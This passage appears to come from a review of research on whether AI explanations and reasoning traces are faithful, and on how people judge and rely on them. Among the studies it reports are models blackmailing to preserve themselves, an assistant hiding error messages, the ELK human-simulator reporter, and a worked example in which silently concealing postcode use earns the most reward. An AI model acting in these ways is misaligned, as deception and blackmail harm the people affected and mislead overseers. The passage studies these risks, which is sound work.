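- **A.** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B.** A sentence that repeats the figures in the problem: 3 sprints, 3 times a week, 60 m each.
- **C.** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
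- **D.** "First, let's understand the components here."

They also saw a hint that, without the crucial sentence, the model would have continued with "So first, maybe I should find". Option B contains the same fact as the target, which makes it tempting, but the problem also states that fact, so the model could still use that fact if B were gone.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, drawn from 30 traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They were right 29.3% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds per question and could earn bonuses for high scores, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

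On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. That answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but the results section gives 40%, and 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Guessing would produce 10 or more right answers about 7% of the time, so even the shared answers were not clearly better than chance.

People averaged 29.3% overall, but they scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. Eighty people guessing blindly would very rarely average as low as 20.9%, so people were following a mistaken idea of how the sentences in Qwen-3's traces fitted together. There were about 25 questions for each model, so the gap between the models may partly depend on which questions the researchers selected.

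### What the deletion test measures

Some questions that people got wrong make the test itself look odd. In one, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. DeepSeek-R1 takes 17 sentences to work out that the total is $64, then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought that sentence depended on the calculation that every second glass costs $3. The correct answer was the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model would have continued with "Therefore, the total cost should be" instead.

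It is hard to see how anyone could have known this. Always choosing the most likely word removes random variation, but it also lets a tiny influence change the text a lot. Suppose the model was 51% likely to double-check its answer and 49% likely to state the total. Deleting "Okay, let's see" could reverse those figures, and the next sentence would change completely even though the probabilities had barely moved. The people who chose the price calculation may still have understood how the model arrived at $64.

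Deleting one sentence at a time also misses needed facts that appear twice. In a question about sheep, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many. The target sentence multiplies 20 by 4. The right answer was the sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep", but most people chose the one saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The multiplication needs that fact too, but deleting the sentence changed nothing because the model repeats the fact just before the target, which people seem to have overlooked.

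Some of the majority's answers were right. In a question about a dance class, most people correctly saw that "16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The overall score was probably low both because people misjudged how much the model depends on phrases that seem like filler and because the test counted some reasonable readings as errors. The study cannot show how much each contributed.

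*Thought Anchors* (2025) distinguishes sentences that set a plan from sentences that carry out calculations the plan has already determined. If a trace works this way, a filler sentence such as "let me break this down step by step" could influence what follows more than a sentence full of figures. One of the download problems in the test fits this idea. Most people chose the sentence about a computer restart, but the model's next question depended on "First, let me break down the problem into parts."

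A better method would remove every copy of an idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this by having a model rewrite the rest of its trace repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. They used a fictional scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair. Every type of sentence seemed about equally important when the researchers removed single sentences. But when they removed ideas completely, plans stood out as more important, and declarations of self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail.

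This supports Levy and colleagues' broader point, although nobody tested human readers. One model's trace contained the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Removing such statements made hardly any difference to the blackmail, even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences into traces, such as ones expressing doubts about the plan. Sentences written by hand or copied from another trace had little effect on the model's decision, while sentences the model might have produced at that point had much larger effects. Cutting a sentence may likewise leave a trace that the model would be unlikely to produce, which is another reason to be careful with deletion tests.

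The sprint and sheep problems come from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions that both models find easy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* suggests that such problems are an unusual place to look for important steps. For every step in a trace, the researchers had the model complete its answer 50 times with the step and 50 times without it, and compared how often it reached its original answer:

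Importance of a step = P(original answer, with the step) − P(original answer, before the step)

On easy problems, fewer steps made a real difference, because the model was already likely to reach its answer. On hard competition problems, almost every response had at least one such step. In one geometry problem, two steps began with a question about whether there was a mistake. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

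Language models that read these traces identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of what would be possible if the text fully revealed those steps. Special training brought a model close to that limit on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but not on traces that ended in a right one, where it remained far below. This suggests that the difficulty Levy and colleagues found is not just a human weakness. The wording of a trace may not contain enough information to show which steps mattered. The traces came from small Qwen models, so traces from larger models may differ.

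### Why impressions fail to identify the useful explanations

People's impressions seem to depend a good deal on how easy a text is to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) gave 100 people one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, or correct steps generated by a simple program. People rated the raw traces lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5, and found them much more demanding and frustrating to read. They rated the program's steps highest, at about 4.6 to 4.9.

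Before the survey, the researchers had trained four small models on each kind of text. The raw traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, so the texts people found easiest to read were usually not the most useful for training. The study did not test faithfulness. Two of its rating questions carry that label, but one asked whether the reasoning had major gaps and the other whether it agreed with the given facts. Still, the raw traces were the only texts in the study that a model had generated on the way to an answer, and people liked them least. Companies that show customers tidy summaries may well get better ratings without telling customers any more about how the model worked.

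People can also prefer reasoning formats that make a model's work harder to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats. People preferred those that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they checked answers better with simpler step-by-step traces. With their preferred formats, they more often reported errors in correct reasoning. They also expressed high trust but showed little willingness to check. The study tested whether people could find errors in the reasoning, which is a different task from finding what caused an answer.

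A rating may also fail to show whether an explanation will help because the explanation's usefulness depends on the next question, which the reader may not yet know. Hase and Bansal give the example of a review that called a film "bittersweet". According to the Anchor explanation, this word was enough for the network to predict a positive review. In the edited version, "bittersweet" became "teary" and the prediction changed to negative. The explanation may have been faithful to the original prediction, but it gave the reader no way to predict the new one because its rule applied only when "bittersweet" was present.

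Explanations can help on average even when readers cannot tell which ones are good. In an invented example, a reader predicts a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions and would get 60 right without explanations. Thirty of the explanations state the model's real criterion and raise her accuracy on those questions from 60% to 90%. Sixty make no difference. Ten are misleading and lower her accuracy on those questions from 60% to 10%. She now gets 27 + 36 + 1 = 64 right, so the explanations contain useful information. If she could recognise and ignore the ten misleading ones, she would get 69 right. But if all 100 are equally fluent, she may feel equally sure about every prediction.

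## Decision experiments on reliance

An explanation can change what people do even if they never rate it or use it to predict a model's behavior. Researchers study this by showing people an AI's answer, with or without an explanation, and recording whether they accept the answer. Accepting or acting on the answer is called *reliance*.

Most of these experiments vary whether the answer is right, not whether the explanation is faithful. They show how explanations persuade people, but give only indirect evidence about faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer, such as the one that cited the loan applicant's misread income, gives the reader a chance to find the mistake. When explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers, the experiments rarely show whether the explanations failed to expose the mistakes or the readers missed them.

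### Why more agreement can look like better decisions

Suppose an AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and people accept a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones. If there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so:

Accuracy of people's decisions = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

Suppose an explanation raises both *r* and *w* by 10 percentage points, so it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) points, which is a rise of 8 points if the AI is right 90% of the time and no change if it is right half the time.

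*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that this problem affected much of the earlier evidence for explanations. In one study it lists, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. The help improved their accuracy, but they would have done better by accepting every AI answer. Results were similar in a nutrition task used by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), where people alone scored 46%, the AI 75% and the two together 74%. Bansal and colleagues also cite Buçinca and colleagues' warning that substitute tasks, such as guessing a model's prediction, can mislead researchers about how well people will decide with the model's help.

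Their own experiments, with 1,626 people, used cases chosen so that the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing just the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

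Stated trust can also rise without better decisions. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 laypeople to choose where to send patrols. An imaginary AI assistant recommended a location in each of eight rounds. Depending on their group, participants saw no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. On a scale from −100 to 100, officers who saw both reported an average trust of 61, compared with 41 for the other officers. This is weak evidence because the 12 officers were split across four groups, and the laypeople reported no such difference in trust.

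No format helped either group trust the assistant more appropriately, for example by following its right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. On average, the officers chose the right location in about four of the eight rounds and the laypeople in about three. Half the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation. Nobody can know where a crime would have happened, so the researchers had to decide which locations counted as right. This makes the experiment weak evidence about real policing.

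### Wrong answers to hard exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates problems they could follow but usually could not solve. They assigned 25 participants to each of five groups. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

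The groups differed in what they saw with the answer:

- nothing;
- a one-sided explanation, which another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote after being told to explain why the answer was correct;
- DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace;
- a summary of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- arguments for and against the answer, also written by DeepSeek-V3.

The paper reports precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were right, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

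Wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

With no explanation, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so people accepted 60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%, of the wrong answers. The paper also reports this share directly. The last two columns below use its figures, which differ from the derived ones by up to 1.3 points.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted (derived) | Wrong answers accepted (reported) | Right answers accepted | Gap between right and wrong |
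|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 58.5% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasoning trace | 55.3% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 52.0% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 20.8 points |

The figures do not fit the abstract's description of them well. The abstract calls reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative", and presents the arguments for and against as the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 or 5 points, and traces hardly changed it, but both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points. People told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none. Overall, 60.4% of judgments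 were correct both in the group that saw traces and in the group that saw arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% for the answer alone.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points, and the main text reports no significance tests. The drop from 54% to 47% with arguments on both sides and the rise to 58% with one-sided explanations could easily be due to chance. The 14-point rises in acceptance of right answers are somewhat better established, since they are about twice their standard error.

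The paper's central measure, "false trust", is the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. It was highest with no explanation (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and arguments on both sides (40.9%). But according to the introduction, traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The likely source of the confusion is that people who read one-sided explanations did accept more wrong answers. Their acceptance of right answers rose proportionally more, so the share that was wrong fell.

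Participants also said how familiar each problem was. On problems they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly with no explanation, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 58.9% with the trace. So for the readers who depended most on the AI, the trace was at least as useful as arguments on both sides, the format that the paper recommends.

After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces on the way to its answers, though they may not have been faithful to its computation. The one-sided explanations got the highest share of yes answers, but a different model wrote them after being given DeepSeek-R1's answers, with no access to its computation.

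### Arguments on both sides

In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make on such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of a half. The answer contained none of them. A list like this may make readers more cautious, but it does not show how the model worked or where it went wrong.

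Caution seems to be less useful to people who can already judge the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 judgments on questions of common sense. They took 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People then rated from 1 to 5 how likely the answer was. (The paper calls this the answer's "plausibility", which is different from the plausibility of an explanation.)

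One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was the bedroom, but GPT-4o generated the counterargument that a bedroom is a communal space in many households.

| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | General questions: right answer | General questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
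| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for an obvious answer, or take the argument to mean that the answer is merely plausible. Arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.75 and 0.65 points and barely changed those of wrong ones. Right answers scored 1.8 to 1.9 points above wrong ones without any argument, but with arguments on both sides the gap fell to 1.0 on the social questions and 1.5 on the general ones.

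The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the raters may have affected the comparison. Ratings of right answers also started near the top of the scale, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Neither problem easily explains why ratings of wrong answers rose with arguments in favour and fell with arguments against.

The two studies suggest that the value of hearing both sides depends on what the reader already knows. A reminder that the answer may be wrong is unlikely to hurt someone who cannot solve a physics problem, but it can only reduce the confidence of someone who already knows that people listen to the radio in bedrooms.

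Bansal and colleagues tried an early version of this idea in a pilot study with three groups of 50 people. One group saw only the words that supported the AI's verdict on a beer review, and another also saw the words that pointed the other way. The second group was less inclined than the first to follow wrong verdicts, but it was also less accurate overall, so in the main study they showed the other side only when the AI was unsure. This did not significantly improve decisions either, though it showed signs of moving people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

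### Flaws that readers notice

Participants in these experiments did not accept everything they read. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a response that make people more careful. Their 308 participants answered eight yes/no factual questions, chosen because most people get them wrong, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The responses varied in whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

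| Added to the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, though some wrote that they saw a lack of sources as a warning sign.

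When there were no sources, people rated how well the explanation justified the answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The researchers had created each explanation by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, whether or not it was. ChatGPT had not chosen these answers, so the explanations could not describe how it had reached them. Kim and colleagues state that they do not assume the explanations are faithful, and the nearly equal ratings show only that people could not tell a justification of a true claim from a justification of a false one.

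Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

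Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*. They had 1,192 people rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see an AI's verdict, and revise their rating if they wished. Half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written to support it.

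A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, which is good evidence that the explanations themselves persuaded people. When the stated reason, even if true, did not support the verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation.

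The claim in the title is less secure. It rests on an unplanned comparison of how far people moved after honest and deceptive explanations. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by one point but down by three, so an AI that contradicts correct beliefs has more room to change them. At least one label in the trivia set was also wrong. The paper labels the explanation that a plane's "black box" is bright orange as deceptive, but it is true.

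A careful reader can find a contradiction, or a reason that doesn't support its conclusion, in the text without knowing anything about the model. An unfaithful explanation may contain neither. The bank's letter about debts is consistent, and high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan, so the skills that protected people in these two experiments would not help the applicant.

### Persuasive style, length and hidden uncertainty

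Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that more persuasive explanations did not increase reliance. They had predicted an increase before the experiment, as might be expected if people judge explanations by their style. They asked 320 people to judge whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student had passed a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

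People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase was smaller with the persuasive style, falling just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with the extreme style. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and people took longer to decide when they saw them. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have made them harder to sway than people who rarely find out.

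The researchers had also predicted that persuasion would make decisions less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the formats. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, which may explain why it did not help. When shown only the prediction, people were better at judging when to follow it.

The length of an explanation had a more consistent effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read language models' explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People were more confident in the answers after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had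 115 words and the typical short one had 34.

The extra words did not help people recognise right answers. The researchers measured this with a score called AUC:

AUC = probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

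This study also compared people's confidence with something inside the model. For each answer, the researchers calculated how much probability the model itself assigned to it. That internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than readers of the ordinary explanations did:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
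| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had usable information about how likely they were to be wrong, but their explanations mostly left it out. This result bears more directly on faithfulness than those of most reliance experiments. If a model gives one option barely more probability than another, an explanation that sounds certain misleads readers about how the model reached its answer, even if every fact in it is true.

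Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high confidence. They did this by selecting responses they had already collected in which the two happened to match. For these responses, readers' confidence was more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Their decisions did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that one of four answers is probably wrong does not show which of the other three is right.

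## Theory of what a reader can know and what training on approval rewards

The experiments measured how well particular readers judged particular explanations. A simple argument shows a limit to how well any reader, however expert, could judge an explanation from its text alone.

### The same text from two models

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, but Anthropic's researchers had traced a different method inside it. A second model that really did carry the 1 could give the same answer, 95, and an identical explanation. The explanation would be faithful only to the second model. A reader who saw just the question, the answer and the explanation would have no basis for rating the two differently.

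Let *t* be everything the reader sees, *r(t)* her rating and *F* the explanation's faithfulness. The rating depends only on *t*, while *F* also depends on the model that produced the explanation. Explanations from two models can therefore have the same *r(t)* and different values of *F*.

Ratings can still track faithfulness if some feature of the text tends to go with it. Suppose half of a bank's refusal letters give exact figures and half are vague, and that 80% of the exact letters are faithful but only 40% of the vague ones. A reader who knew this could rate the exact letters higher and would do better than chance. There is a ceiling on how much better. If *m(t)* is the average faithfulness of all explanations with the text *t*, then:

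Highest possible correlation between ratings and faithfulness = √(variance of *m(t)* / variance of *F*)

If a faithful letter counts as 1 and an unfaithful one as 0, the variance of *F* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The averages of 0.8 and 0.4 are each 0.2 from the overall average of 0.6, so their variance is 0.04. The ceiling is √(0.04/0.24), or about 0.41. If the bank then put exact figures in every letter without changing its model, the ceiling would drop to zero, and no reader could tell from the letters that this had happened.

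Overlap scores have the same limit because they compare an explanation with prior human knowledge. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that this knowledge is independent of the model.

Real models sometimes come close to the imagined case. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a misleading hint changes a model's answer but leaves its reasoning trace almost the same, so the trace hardly reflects the change in what produced the answer.

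### Whether readers can learn from many examples

People who read hundreds of explanations could learn which kinds to trust only if they found out which explanations were faithful. The bank's letters show that such learning is possible in principle, but ordinary use at best tells readers which answers were right.

She could also catch many unfaithful explanations by testing the model with related questions, as the simulatability studies did. But passing these tests is weaker evidence of faithfulness than failing them is of unfaithfulness. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself, and that an explanation can only be judged faithful provisionally, because a later test might reveal an inconsistency.

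*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a model whose intermediate and final results are always correct may still compute the final result directly, without using the intermediate one. Only an intervention, such as overwriting the intermediate result, can show whether the final result depends on it.

Two programs can sort every list into the same order by different methods, so even knowing all of a model's outputs may not reveal how it reasons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore separates explanations that match a model's outputs from those that match its internal steps. Many tests of faithfulness nevertheless rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

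*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If a faithful and an unfaithful mechanism respond identically to a set of tests, no detector that uses only those responses can tell them apart. This is close to the same-text argument, with test results in place of the text. The proof does not show how often real models respond identically. A loan applicant would have little reason to care which of two models the bank used if both responded identically to every possible change in the application. But nobody can run every test, so an unfaithful model can pass by looking right on only the tests people run.

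This matters most where people cannot check the answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers add a "reporter", a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

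- The *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Their answers differ only when a thief tampers with the camera well enough to fool a person. The direct translator then reports the theft, and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces those mistakes. This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. It still answers the objection, because a reader who had learned from any number of checkable cases would trust both reporters equally.

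There is also some evidence that signs of faithfulness learned in one setting work badly in another. Mohammad and colleagues tested automatic detectors on 14,996 reasoning traces. One type had an AUC of 0.77 in its original setting but only 0.48, no better than guessing, in other languages. They also found that over 80% of the instability in detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, so averaging several runs would solve part of the problem. People might learn signs that carry over better, but nobody has shown that they do.

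### What readers respond to instead

Psychologists studied why false explanations seem right long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it had not.

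Another of their experiments resembles a planted-cue test on people. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of intended answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. Instead, they said things like "Tide is the best-known detergent". When asked directly, about a third agreed that the words had probably influenced them.

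Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who explain their own behaviour mostly judge which causes would be plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them. If so, observers should give much the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged four of her qualities and reported how far each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations.

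| Quality judged | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants described their judgments of intelligence accurately, but observers did just as well (0.98), so the accuracy did not require self-knowledge. Similarly, other models' explanations predicted a language model's answers almost as well as its own explanations did. Each correlation in the human study rests on only five facts, so the low ones are very imprecise, and Nisbett and Wilson go too far in calling the accuracy of the reports behind them "literally nil".

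Nobody in these experiments rated an explanation, so any conclusion about readers is an inference. If an explainer and a listener share theories about causes, an explanation based on those theories will sound right to the listener whether or not it is true in that case. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can draw on the same theories.

Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed and note that no research programme was continuing its experiments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people knew the *causes* of a decision,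 which is different from introspection about the process of deciding. This is a serious objection to using the study as evidence against introspection, but it matters less here because a faithful explanation has to get the causes right.

People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, then write step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in adult novices, experts and children. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy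 answers from AI could strengthen the illusion, particularly when people mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. The illusion would help explain why users of the diet app felt they understood the processing after reading explanations with no content.

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people descriptions of psychological phenomena with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that the first of the three experiments had 81 novices. According to the review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, the neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying and had no effect on the good ones.

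This result has held up fairly well. Weisberg's team found it again among students in a neuroscience course, and a follow-up showed that it did not depend on jargon or on the length of the explanation. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that experts in the follow-up thought the added neuroscience made the good explanations worse. But *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate a related claim, that pictures of brains make explanations more convincing.

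*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people tend to prefer explanations that are longer, include more causes or attach an uninformative label to the phenomenon. A language model can write explanations with all of these features regardless of what it computed.

### How training on approval could reward omission

The case for expecting harm from training on approval is an argument about incentives. A lack of relationship between ratings and faithfulness would not alone make such training harmful.

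Agarwal and colleagues argue that training chatbots on human preferences amounts to optimising for plausibility and could conflict with faithfulness. A model first learns to imitate human text, which already makes its explanations sound human. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

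In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model that predicts epilepsy cites a patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, when it actually relied on the number of days since the last appointment. A doctor would presumably prefer that explanation to a faithful one, but the paper does not test this possibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a similar incentive in a system with two parts. A selector highlights words in a film review, and a predictor that sees only those words decides whether the review is positive. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. Suppose "Iran" is the stronger sign of a negative review in the training data, so that changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the verdict. People avoid giving such a reason, and the selector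 has learned to imitate the words people highlight. The process then runs as follows:

1. The selector settles on "negative" because of the word "Iran".
2. It highlights "disappointed", which people find acceptable.
3. The predictor sees "disappointed" and returns "negative". It has learned that the word is reliable, because the selector highlights it only after settling on "negative".

The highlight is faithful by the usual standard for such systems, because the predictor received no other input. But the highlight does not contain the word that determined the verdict.

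Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that plausibility is an incentive of whoever gives the explanation rather than a property of the explanation. The person receiving it wants to understand the decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that a wrong one is right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue", and compare its effect on a wrong answer to turning an innocent mistake into a lie.

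Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of training by a judge who sees only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the judge takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards hiding them. In general, the judge's score is an average over the things she thinks may have happened:

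Score = average of *G(s′)* over the possible events *s′*, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is, given what she saw

Here *G* is the true value of the events. An assistant that maximises this score may not behave in the truly best way. Lang and colleagues prove that when it does not, it leads the judge to overestimate its results more than the best behaviour would, accepts worse results to make a good impression, or does both. Their proof assumes that the assistant does not write the judge's evidence, so it does not directly cover a model that explains its own answers, which has, if anything, more control over what the judge sees.

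### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts which borrowers will repay with an accuracy of 0.6 if it ignores their postcodes and 0.9 if it uses them. During training, a judge reads each explanation and dislikes any mention of a postcode. The reward is the model's accuracy, minus 0.5 if the explanation acknowledges the postcode:

- Using the postcode and acknowledging it earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
- Ignoring the postcode earns 0.6.
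- Using the postcode silently earns 0.9.

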